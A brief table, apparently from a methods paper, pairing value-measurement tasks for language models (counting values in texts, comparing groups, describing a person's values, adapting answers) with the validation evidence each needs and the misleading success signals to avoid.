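| Counting a value in a collection | An annotated sample of similar texts (about 50 documents worked for news and manifestos), and thresholds matched to it | A high macro-F1 |
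| Comparing groups of texts | At least 20 annotated documents from each group, and preferably more, used to correct that group's figure | An accurate total for all groups together |
| Describing a person's values | Her own answers, given before she sees the model's; conversations from several relationships; a "no data" option | Her approval after reading the model's explanation |
| Adapting an answer to a user | Ratings of the answers themselves, including answers to people whose values are unusual for their country | Correct guesses about the user's background or values |
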